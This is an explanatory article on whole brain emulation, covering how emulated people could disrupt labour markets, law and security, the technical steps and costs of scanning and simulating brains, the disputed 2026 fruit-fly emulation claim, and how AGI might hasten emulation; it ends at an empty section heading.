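# Whole brain emulation: how copying human minds into software could destabilise economies, politics and security

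## What whole brain emulation is and why it is thought destabilising

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model. If the model were accurate enough, it would behave as that brain would have, and for the same internal reasons. A running emulation of a human brain is an emulated person, which some writers call an "upload" or "em".

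Nobody has emulated a human brain. The Allen Institute, a Seattle research institute, said in May 2026 that the goal was a few decades away, and the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) allow in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that it may never be feasible. Still, people have argued about its social effects for more than thirty years. A person who existed as software could do things that no person has ever been able to do, and labour markets, courts and armies all work on the assumption that nobody can.

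In a hypothetical example, a laboratory makes a single scan of the brain of a structural engineer who is twenty years into her career and very good at checking bridge designs. With today's methods, the scan would have to follow her death. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which technicians fix the brain chemically, remove it, and cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick. In this example, the engineer gave her consent and then died young, and the laboratory now has a file and a program that can run it.

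### What counts as an emulation

The word comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another machine's programs by reproducing its low-level functions. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, carried it over to brains and gave it a strict form. Describe the brain by a state x(t), which changes at each step by a rule f that depends on the inputs I, and which produces an output O(t) through a function g:

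x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model has a state X, a rule F and an output function G. The model *simulates* the brain if, starting from a closely matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f after relabelling the states one for one. A model that uses a different rule and relies on G to adjust the results until they match is only a simulation.

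No brain model would pass this test for long if the test were applied literally. Brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, so two runs from almost the same starting point drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise. What the emulated engineer says on Tuesday can then differ from what the original would have said, as long as the original might have said it.

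Most existing computer models of brains are looser simulations, which reproduce some activity or behaviour without matching its causes in any individual brain. Sandberg and Bostrom set out increasingly demanding criteria for success, which show how much separates such simulations from emulation. A model meets a low criterion if it produces activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. It meets a higher one if it learns and behaves like a human being, though not like a specific person. Only at the level they call "individual brain emulation" does the model keep most of the memories and skills of the person whose brain it was. A client who wanted this engineer would need a model at that level.

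An emulation of her would differ from an AI trained to imitate her. A company could train a language model on her reports and emails, and the model might write a memo that her colleagues took for hers. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss the same kind of imitation using a diary. They argue that a diary holds far less information than one would need to pin down the brain that wrote it, so a model trained on it will probably invent an answer when asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none, though an employer who only wants bridges checked may not care about the difference. Max Schons, who led the project behind that work, told the Allen Institute that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, since they replicate some human behaviour on a quite different architecture.

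A "digital twin" of the brain comes closer because it represents one individual. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, researchers build the twin from measurements of a specific person and keep correcting it as new measurements come in. Researchers intend it for medical uses, such as testing a treatment on the model before giving it to the patient, and current versions reproduce only selected features of the brain. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) assumes that an emulation, by contrast, would carry on separately from the original person and change with its own experiences.

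"Mind uploading" often means the same technology plus the claim that the person has moved into the computer and survives there. The philosopher Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two ways this might happen, by replacing parts of the brain gradually or by scanning the brain and loading the result into a machine. It is an open question whether the emulated engineer has experiences, and also whether she is the same woman. The physicist Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that the question of identity would stay open even if someone settled whether she has experiences.

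Most of the economic and security arguments require only that an emulation can hold down a human job, not that it has mental states. Sandberg and Bostrom call this "social role-fit emulation" and think it requires no strong metaphysical assumptions. Shulman (2010) similarly argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that sufficiently similar emulations could replace people in almost any cognitive task, whether or not we credit them with mental states.

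### What changes when a person is software

Whole brain emulation is thought destabilising mainly because emulations can be copied. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) describes how an operator could read out the state of one emulated brain and write it into a second machine while the first kept running. Copying an emulated engineer with twenty years of experience would produce a second engineer with the same experience, identical at first but diverging from then on. A biological engineer can train an apprentice, but that takes years and produces a different person. Kent adds that the scan is probably the expensive part, so a thousand emulations of one engineer would cost much less than one emulation each of a thousand engineers.

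Unlike a biological brain, an emulation could run at different speeds, depending on its hardware. Hanson worked out an example, assuming nanomechanical computers, in which an emulated person with a body about 7 millimetres tall moves and thinks about 260 times faster than we do. A year of thought would then take less than a day and a half. An emulation could also run more slowly to save on computing. Hanson doubts that great speed would be profitable at first, because early emulated workers would spend their time waiting for ordinary colleagues and for physical processes that run at human pace.

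An operator could also pause the emulated engineer between contracts, and she would notice only that the date had changed. A biological person goes on eating and ageing whether or not there is work for her. Stored copies would serve as backups, so if a machine were lost, the engineer would lose only what had happened since the last save.

Unlike a biological worker, an emulation can be restored to an earlier state, and Shulman describes a way of working that relies on this. The operator saves the engineer's state regularly and identifies the moment when she was at her best, rested and undistracted. For each short job, he starts a new copy from that moment and deletes it when the job is done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Bradley and Saad include a similar practice in their fictional case of Emma, an emulation that a company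 blends from the scans of thousands of volunteers. Her makers find that she does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant vacation, so they keep returning her to that belief.

Editing an emulation would be riskier. In Shulman's account, experimenters could alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Most attempts would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. The experimenters would delete those copies and start again from the original, which a surgeon operating on a living brain cannot do. They would keep the rare improvement and could then copy it as often as they liked.

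A thief could also steal a copy of an emulated engineer. Her colleagues might not notice, as they would if a biological engineer were kidnapped, and the thief could make more copies. Hanson imagines pirates stealing a single copy of an emulated person, turning it into millions, and torturing them into working as slaves in hidden places. Shulman expects the temptation to be greater than in today's software piracy, because emulated labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than any program does now.

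Companies already copy, store, roll back and modify the AI systems they sell, so none of this is unique to emulations. Bradley and Saad expect easy copying and cheap labour from advanced AI as much as from emulations. An emulation, though, would have a particular person's skills, loyalties and memories, and would very likely answer to that person's name and take an interest in their savings.

### How a working emulation could do damage

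A technology is destabilising if it changes what people, firms or states can do, or what they gain by acting first, faster than institutions can adjust. The closest use of the word in writing about emulation is in Eckersley and Sandberg's *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), which applies it to relations between states. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners of computing time could enforce their property rights, and more likely to destabilise geopolitics if computing time were easy to steal. They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived earlier, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

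This is why an emulation that works exactly as intended could still disrupt a society. Suppose the emulated engineer is honest, careful and glad of the work, and the firm that hires her wants a second one. She agrees to be copied because she expects the copy to find life worth living on a bridge-checker's pay, even after hardware costs. She would have the same reason to agree to a third copy, or a thousandth.

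Hanson worked through the example of a contract lawyer. Even if only a few emulated people accept such terms, lawyers' pay in that field falls to near the lowest wage that any one of them will take. Many of the existing lawyers lose their jobs even though the profession has grown, and a large fraction of those now practising are copies of one person. In this example, nobody has cheated, malfunctioned or intended any harm.

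The effect on wages is the easiest to follow, but copying people could also disrupt law and politics. Hanson asks which copies a court should punish for a crime one of them committed, and he expects that "one man, one vote" would need substantial modification. If each copy had a vote, anyone who could pay for enough hardware could legally buy an election by running more copies.

AI researchers usually worry about direct harms, in which an AI system does something dangerous or a person uses one to do it. An indirect risk is harm that AI progress causes by changing technologies, incentives or institutions. If AI tools sped up the tracing of neurons and emulation arrived years earlier as a result, the collapse of the engineer's profession would be an indirect risk of AI, even though no AI system had done anything dangerous. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because 80,000 Hours' *Whole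 brain emulation* counts an emulated brain as a kind of AI.

A destabilising technology can still be good on balance. Hanson thinks that total wealth would rise, that people who owned a broad mix of assets could stop working and still grow richer, and that governments would do better to tax copying than to forbid it. He also sees no clear military implications beyond the speed of the transition and the general risks of change. Shulman, and Eckersley and Sandberg, worry more about security. The optimistic case also rests on a demanding condition, that people spread their savings before their wages fall or that politicians compensate those who did not. Hanson concedes that political systems have often failed to reach such bargains.

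All of these arguments describe what would follow if emulation worked and if running an emulated engineer became cheaper than employing a biological one. They are not evidence that either will happen. Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions behind the first condition. One is that a model can ignore everything below some level of detail, coarser than single atoms, and still get the brain's behaviour right. If there is no such level, they say, emulation is infeasible. Hanson's essay adds the condition, stated in its title, that emulation comes before human-level AI. That condition looks harder to meet than it did in 1994. Bradley and Saad describe progress towards fine-grained emulation as modest compared with what the leading AI companies have achieved. The usual reply, which Sandberg and Bostrom gave, is that even an unlikely event deserves study if its consequences would be large enough.

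### How the question developed

Discussion of emulation's social effects predates the technical plan for building it. In a 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson predicted a sharp transition to a world in which emulated people multiply and wages fall. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom listed the engineering requirements for emulation, drawing on an Oxford workshop that had deliberately left social consequences aside. Shulman argued in 2010 that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion to further the group's aims. In 2014 Eckersley and Sandberg asked whether the order in which the research proceeds could make emulation safer. In his book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, Bostrom treated emulation as one route to machines more capable than people. Judging by the considerations that 80,000 Hours adapted from the book,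 he also weighed whether taking that route first would reduce the danger from AI or add a second dangerous transition. Hanson expanded his scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. A reviewer at Econlib was willing to assume that emulation would work, but complained that Hanson's reasoning from there on was not rigorous enough.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, returned to the engineering and again set ethical and social questions aside. So the people who know most about the technology have written little about its effects, and those who write about the effects mostly take the technology as given. Both groups are small, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

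## What it would take to emulate a human brain

To turn the engineer's brain into a working program, technicians would have to preserve it, image it, trace its neurons and synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), and record which molecules sit at those junctions. Modellers would then need rules for simulating how activity in the mapped brain changes over time, a computer large enough to run the simulation, and a body and surroundings for it to act in. Researchers have carried out some version of every step on small animals or tiny tissue samples. Errors and gaps at each step carry over to the next, so a good scan alone would not produce an emulation.

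A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but its synapses are harder to count. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), does not settle on a number. Some computing estimates assume 170 trillion, or about 2,000 per neuron. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* quotes figures for connections per neuron that imply a total of 260 to 520 trillion.

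### Preserving and imaging the brain

Chemical fixing after death stops decay and holds the cells in place for cutting. No later step can recover a structure that fixing distorts or a molecule that it washes away. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the resolution of single synapses is about one cubic millimetre, so we don't yet know from imaging whether fixing would preserve a whole human brain well enough throughout.

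Neural activity disappears at death, so researchers have to record it beforehand. Zanichelli and colleagues want such recordings to set the model values that the wiring doesn't determine and to check the finished model against the living brain. Researchers record single neurons in people only in clinical settings, and these recordings sample extremely small volumes. To emulate a particular person's brain, modellers would therefore have to infer almost all of its function from its structure.

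Imaging turns the fixed brain into a stack of pictures with a resolution of roughly 10 to 20 nanometres, sharp enough to follow the thinnest fibres and pick out synapses. Every method that comes near this resolution works on dead tissue, which can be kept for years. Functional MRI and EEG cover a whole living brain but cannot separate one neuron from the next. Light can resolve cells in living tissue but scatters as it goes deeper, and even three-photon techniques typically reach only 1 to 1.3 millimetres into a mouse's brain. Electron microscopes need ultrathin slices. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel so that light microscopes can resolve smaller details. X-rays pass through thicker pieces, but the X-ray images that first resolved single synapses came from frozen tissue set in radiation-resistant resin.

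Images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres in each direction would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Their web summary gives half as much, which would be consistent with storing one byte per image point instead of two. Recent AI methods have compressed electron microscope images by up to 128 times without impairing the later tracing of neurons. Compression at that rate would reduce the total to tens of exabytes, or tens of millions of terabytes.

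Nobody has tested the cost estimates for imaging a whole mammalian brain. Asimov Press cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. A human brain has between 2,000 and 3,500 times the volume. Scaling the mouse estimate by volume gives 200,000 to 350,000 microscope-years and a cost of $400 billion to $1 trillion. An informal memo posted online in 2026 gives a lower figure, on the order of $100 billion. The memo's figures are rough, and an AI model wrote most of the appendices that contain its calculations.

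Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper, but that depends on an instrument nobody has built. LICONN swells tissue about 16-fold and images it finely enough to trace every neuron, but it took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. At that pace, one microscope would need between 700,000 and 1.1 million years to image a human brain. Another system, ExA-SPIM, collects image points more than 50 times faster and has imaged whole mouse brains in a day per colour channel, but its images are far too coarse for tracing neurons. The memo estimates that an instrument with ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's sharpness could image a human brain in about 16,000 microscope-years for $4 billion. These microscopes cost about $175,000 to $250,000 each, so a project could in principle buy thousands and finish in a year or two.

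### Tracing the wiring and adding molecular detail

The tracing step turns the images into the connectome. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses along it. Its two main kinds of mistake are splitting one neuron into pieces and merging two neurons into one. A single false merger can attach a long branch, with all its synapses, to the wrong cell. People then correct the result by hand.

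Until recently, this correction was the most expensive part of the pipeline. The Wellcome estimate for the mouse was $7–21 billion for human proofreading, or $100–300 for each of its 70 million neurons, compared with a few hundred million dollars for imaging. Asimov Press now thinks a full mouse map is feasible in about five years for a total of $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron. One reason is a Google tracing tool, PATHFINDER, which can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. Another is a labelling method from the nonprofit E11 Bio, in which neurons carry different combinations of 18 proteins so that software can recognise distant fragments as the same cell. In E11 Bio's test on mouse hippocampus, the labels made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

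At $100 per neuron, roughly the cost in recent zebrafish projects, mapping a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion, compared with about $120 billion at the projected mouse price. Nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at that price, and even at PATHFINDER's pace a cubic millimetre takes about 15,000 hours. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe proofreading as an important bottleneck in mammals, whose neurons are large and intricately branched. In the cubic-millimetre human sample, experts had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

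A wiring diagram also leaves out most of the chemistry. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but very little about which receptors it carries or which transmitter it releases, and these determine how strongly one neuron affects another and whether it excites or inhibits it. Expansion microscopy keeps much of this information, because technicians can stain the swollen tissue for particular proteins, and one team has stained for more than 20 in a single mouse specimen. Nobody knows how many a faithful model would need. If a project destroyed the engineer's brain and later learned that it had missed an important molecule, it could not scan the brain again.

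A connectome alone can be misleading, as research on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows. Biologists first mapped the worm's wiring in 1986. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict. Some travelled outside the synapses, carried by molecules that drift between cells.

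### From a map to something that runs

The functional model supplies the missing rules. In one of the simplest versions, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, each neuron i has a voltage Vᵢ that follows

τ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V_rest) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

Here sⱼ(t) is the signal arriving from neuron j, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i (negative if it inhibits), and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value. When Vᵢ crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The scan shows which wᵢⱼ are not zero and gives some indication of their size. More detailed models split each neuron into compartments and track the channels that let ions through its membrane.

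Firing takes milliseconds and is the part neuroscientists understand best. The equations are decades old, though it is still unclear how much detail they need. Over the next few hundred milliseconds to seconds, a busy synapse temporarily strengthens or weakens, and standard models can include that too. Lasting changes in strength develop over minutes and hours. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones, influenced by sleep, hormones, gene activity and protein production. Modellers have rules for some of these slower changes, but the rules come mostly from stimulating small samples in the laboratory. Nobody can check them by imaging the same synapses at full resolution days apart, because the first scan destroys the tissue.

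If a model leaves out the slow rules, every wᵢⱼ keeps the value it had at the scan. The emulated engineer might follow a conversation for a while, because activity already circulating in a network can hold information briefly. But nothing she heard would change her connections, so once that activity died away she would return to the state recorded in the scan. Even the hour-long jobs in Shulman's scheme require a worker who remembers at the end of the hour what she was asked at the start. Slightly wrong rules might be worse than none, because the engineer would learn differently from the way she used to and could drift further from the original the longer she ran.

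People in the field disagree on whether a model that cannot learn counts as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues require at least nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, a diversity of cell types, neurons modelled in at least as much detail as the simple kind above, and a timescale fine enough for single spikes, but not plasticity. Asimov Press also requires plasticity, hormones and some cells that are not neurons, and finds no existing model that meets all its requirements.

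Recordings could in principle fill in the unknown values, but they would have to be far more extensive than today's. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on the activity of 284 worms, and the best predicted neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Each doubling of the data cut the prediction error by a factor of about 1.57. On that trend, forecasts of around two minutes would require data from about 8,400 worms. Recording activity alone is also a weak way to find the underlying rule, because many different sets of values can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that stimulate or silence chosen neurons, such as Randi and colleagues' work on the worm's head. Reliable control of single neurons is still a technical challenge in zebrafish larvae, and it is far out of reach for a whole human brain.

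### The computer and the body

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing load for two kinds of neuron. In the mouse, a neuron modelled as a single point takes about 0.3 million operations per second, and one with five compartments takes up to 4 million. The memory comes to 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. If human neurons are similar, 86 billion of them would need:

| Neuron model | Operations per second, neurons only | Memory |
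|---|---|---|
| Single point | about 26 million billion | about 1.3 petabytes |
| Five compartments | about 340 million billion | about 2.6 petabytes |

Simulating the synapses takes much more arithmetic than simulating the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating the whole human brain in real time would take about 10 exaFLOP/s, or ten billion billion operations per second, and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Simulating lasting plasticity would add to these requirements.

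Memory is the tighter limit. The largest GPUs that Zanichelli and colleagues consider hold 288 gigabytes, so the five-compartment model would need about 9,000 of them just for storage, and those chips would have to exchange signals fast enough to stay synchronised. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips (the H100 is an Nvidia processor with 80 gigabytes of memory). This estimate assumes that the software updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. Most neurons fire just a few times a second, so this removes most of the arithmetic, but the chips still have to hold every synapse in memory. The lower figure also assumes that a large share of the weakest synapses can be deleted without harm, which nobody has tested in a simulation of this kind.

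In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran the closest thing to a full-scale trial, simulating 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs at 1/120th of real speed. According to Asimov Press, they had no human connectome, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan. They also limited each neuron to an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than a real neuron has. The simulation showed that a computer can handle that many neurons, but it did not copy any particular person's brain.

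An emulation also needs sensory input and a way to act. The modellers have to turn light, sound and touch into activity in the right sensory neurons, and turn the activity of motor neurons into movement or speech. They also have to supply hormones and other signals from the body. An emulated engineer who only typed could do without legs, but she would probably still need a model of hunger, tiredness and a heartbeat, because her brain had worked with them all her life.

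### Where each organism stands

Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, with the mouse model from Asimov Press.

| Organism | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded together | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten, from different animals | About half | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% | Single circuits, and forecasts of brain activity |
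| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands | Whole brain, with some feeding and grooming responses |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | About 1 million | A 50,000-neuron column of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% | Tiny clinical samples | Simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

The wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans was published forty years ago, but no one has yet emulated the animal. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl. A later model, BAAIWorm, feeds sensory input back into the simulated nervous system and reproduces the zigzag path a worm takes towards an attractive chemical. This model covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons, and no worm model yet includes neuropeptides, the slow chemical messengers that the animal relies on heavily. Individual worms also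 differ more than biologists once assumed. Two genetically identical adults may differ in 40 to 50% of their synapses, and modellers do not know how much of this variation matters.

The zebrafish larva is transparent, which makes it the best vertebrate for recording brain activity. Researchers have filmed more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes, and they are now mapping the same animal's wiring. When they finish, modellers will for the first time have both wiring and activity from nearly the whole brain of one vertebrate, and can test how well the wiring predicts the activity. The film has only about one frame a second, which is too slow to capture individual spikes.

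The most successful models in mice do not use a map of the brain's wiring. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes one from Stanford, a neural network that was trained on large recordings from mouse visual cortex and predicts how neurons will respond to new images. Projects to map the wiring are moving from one cubic millimetre to ten, which is still only 2 to 3% of the mouse brain.

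Stanford is now attempting something comparable for people. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November that scientists there will spend five years collecting data to train a model of the human brain, but that its usefulness and feasibility remain in question. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten rounds of experiments. In the first, volunteers watch and describe natural scenes while a 7-tesla MRI scanner and, separately, magnetic sensors record their brain activity. The Slovenian magazine Monitor, in *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov* (2026), compares the approach to a large language model, with brain activity in place of text.

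The project's "digital twin" will be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, not an emulation, because it will learn which patterns of brain activity tend to follow others. Scanners of this kind record the combined activity of a great many neurons and do not reveal synapses, so the model cannot contain the wiring of anyone's brain and would not contain a volunteer's memories. It may still be enough to guide treatment for brain disorders, which is one of the project's stated aims.

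### The fruit fly claim of March 2026

The boldest claim so far came in March 2026, when Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a simulated fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself, and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Wissner-Gross wrote that the system closed the loop from perception to action "for the first time in a whole-brain emulation", as quoted in ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly’s brain to Matrix* (2026). The company said it would try a mouse next and eventually a human.

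A few days later, Eon Systems published a more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had combined parts that other groups and some of its own members had already published. The brain was a 2024 model by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues. It uses integrate-and-fire neurons wired according to the fly connectome, with the sign of each connection (excitatory or inhibitory) inferred from images of its synapses. A second model supplied the visual system. The body was NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a real fly.

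The brain model and the virtual fly body exchanged information every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar on the legs or mouthparts activated taste neurons in the brain model, and virtual dust activated touch neurons in the antennae. The software then read a handful of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, controlled steering, another controlled walking speed, and others triggered grooming and feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate the movements of real flies, turned these commands into leg movements.

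So the connectome did not control the legs. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these descending neurons. They feed into a nerve cord, roughly the insect's spinal cord, which Eon's model left out. Eon's engineers chose by hand how much a given neuron's firing should turn the body. Eon called the visual input somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on what the simulated fly did. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing. Eon concluded that the result did not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

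Neuroscientists objected to how the company had presented the work. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that without published details nobody could tell whether Eon's was more accurate. According to the article, Eon trained its networks with deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward, whereas Eon's account describes connections set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. On either description, the fly's gait is not evidence about its brain. Shiu largely accepted the criticism. "This is not a full blown copy of a fly," he said, and he suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. He also co-wrote the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues,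 which discloses that he holds equity in Eon.

The brain model does support a weaker claim: as in real flies, activity starting at sugar-sensing neurons reaches the motor neurons for feeding, and activity starting at the antennae reaches the neurons for grooming. Shiu and colleagues had shown this in 2024, before the model had a body. Other groups have since turned to the nerve cord, which Eon left out. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) uses the wiring of the brain and cord together. According to its subtitle, *The cyborg fly* (2026) found that reflexes still work with engineered actuators, while coordination needs stand-ins.

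### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington posted an experimental reply, *The digital sphinx*. They attached a network built from the worm's connectome, with 302 neurons and fixed connections, to a simulated fruit fly. Sensory signals from the fly's body went into the worm network, and a second, trainable network used the output of the worm's motor neurons to drive the fly's legs. The team then used deep reinforcement learning to adjust the trainable network until the fly's movements matched those of real walking flies.

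The fly walked convincingly under the control of a worm's brain, and an observer who saw only the walking could not have told that the brain wasn't a fly's. All the learning had taken place in the trainable network, and the team suspected that random wiring would have worked just as well as the worm's. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the trained part is an output function G that corrects the results of the wrong rule F until they match the correct ones.

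Reviewers at the journal *eLife* pointed out gaps in the experiment. The team did not run the obvious comparison with shuffled or random wiring. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so their network may have supplied a rhythm useful for walking, and a reviewer suspected that the worm's brain would do worse at something like visual navigation. The sphinx is also not a reconstruction of Eon's fly, since Eon had not published enough for anyone to rebuild it. The study does establish that convincing behaviour is possible with the wrong brain. One reviewer asked how the team would have found out that their model was meaningless if they had not known it from the start.

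Researchers can test an emulation of a small animal in several ways. They can hold back some recordings and see whether the model predicts them. They can silence the same neuron in the animal and the model and compare what happens. They can also scramble the connectome and retrain everything else. If the behaviour comes back, the wiring was not responsible for it. Zanichelli and colleagues want standard tests that combine embodied behaviour with such interventions, and note that the field has none yet. Eon says it is drafting its own framework for grading emulations.

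Very little of this carries over to the engineer. Nobody could have recorded her neurons one by one while she lived, and after the scan researchers would have no living brain to compare with the model. They would have to show in fish, flies and mice that they can infer function from structure, then trust that the method works for her. Otherwise they would have to rely mostly on behaviour, which the sphinx calls into question as evidence. Some behaviour would be much harder to fake than walking, though. If the builders had trained no part of the model on her letters or her work, and it could still describe a childhood kitchen that only her sister remembered, the description would almost certainly have come from the scan. A useful control would be to build a model from a stranger's scan in the same way and ask it about the kitchen too.

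## How AI progress could bring emulation about, and how suddenly

AI attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year in funding. Brain emulation probably receives only the low tens of millions, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the informal 2026 memo behind the chip estimates above. The timing of emulation may therefore depend more on AI companies than on neuroscientists. AI software already traces neurons, and the AI industry is building the computers that emulations would run on. More capable AI could also take over emulation research.

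### What AI can speed up and what stays physical

AI has helped most so far with tracing neurons. Google trained its PATHFINDER tool on thousands of neurons that people had traced and checked, to teach it how real neurons branch and curve. When the tool proposes joining two fragments, it scores how plausible the resulting neuron would be and rejects implausible joins. According to Asimov Press, this reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

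A human brain would need a larger reduction in human labour than that. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have imaged, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for about 150 million people. An 80-fold reduction would still require nearly two million people for a year, so tracing has to become almost fully automatic. Max Schons, who wrote the Asimov Press article, reports that many experts think this is close.

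AI might also help find the functional model. Schons expects researchers to rely more on methods that infer a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, though he calls this approach speculative. Such methods need training data. According to the memo, each example would measure how a neuron of a known type, in a known state, changes over a given time when it receives a known input.

Laboratories could collect these examples by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and fixing them to read out their molecules. By the memo's estimate, a million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many a faithful model would need. Researchers could instead simulate the molecules inside a synapse, which costs 1,000 to 10,000 times more per measurement with current algorithms. A very capable AI might find much better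 algorithms, but dish experiments would still have to wait for neurons to grow. Either way, the field would probably pay most of this cost only once, because people's brains seem to differ more in their wiring than in the rules their neurons follow.

Other parts of the work would stay slow however capable the AI. Each batch of cultured neurons takes one to three months to mature, and preparing a brain chemically for scanning takes at least several weeks. Imaging a brain within a year would require about 16,000 microscopes, far more than exist today, and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Imaging it in three months would require about four times as many of both. Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of which are limited by the speed of chemical reactions. If tracing took half of a project's time and AI made it instantaneous, the project would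 still take half as long as before.

A superintelligent AI might look for a completely different way to scan brains. The memo's author is sceptical, because a scan must extract petabytes of information from 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue with features only 15 nanometres across. No known physical channel could carry that much information out of a living brain without damaging it. DNA barcoding, which turns the mapping of connections into a gene-sequencing problem, would require a virus to deliver a unique barcode to each of 86 billion neurons while the person was alive. The author admits to not having thought very hard about what a superintelligence could invent, so this judgement covers only known methods and doesn't rule out new ones.

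### How long emulation might take after AGI

Many of these arguments turn on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* asks how quickly emulation could follow if AGI arrived tomorrow, and concludes that it would take about a year or more. The estimate assumes that AI makes tracing, programming and experimental design essentially free, and then adds up the physical work:

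| Stage | Time | Why it cannot go much faster |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the functional model | 3–12 months | Two to four batches of neurons have to mature, including one to check the rules |
| Emulating a mouse | 2–4 months | At least one brain has to go through the whole process, and each correction takes weeks or months |
| Scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2–4 months | Tissue preparation and imaging, with extra time for each round of staining |

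The stages must largely happen in that order. Researchers can learn little from a mouse emulation until they have some rules to run it with, and scanning destroys the brain, so they would want a working mouse emulation before they scanned a human brain. The ranges add up to between 7 and 20 months. The very optimistic estimate is about six months, which assumes that everything works the first time and that someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. More than a year is more realistic. Long-term behaviour is especially hard to check, and a cautious team might want to emulate a monkey before a human.

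I would be a mistake to read this year as a forecast of when emulation will arrive.

The time to emulation is counted from when AI can remove every bottleneck except the physical ones, which the first AGI may not be able to do. Somebody also has to want an emulation enough to pay for it when AI can already do most of the work. By the memo's rough estimate, spending $100 million before AGI would bring emulation forward by only about a week, because a capable AI would redo most of the preparatory research better.

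### What the forecasts say

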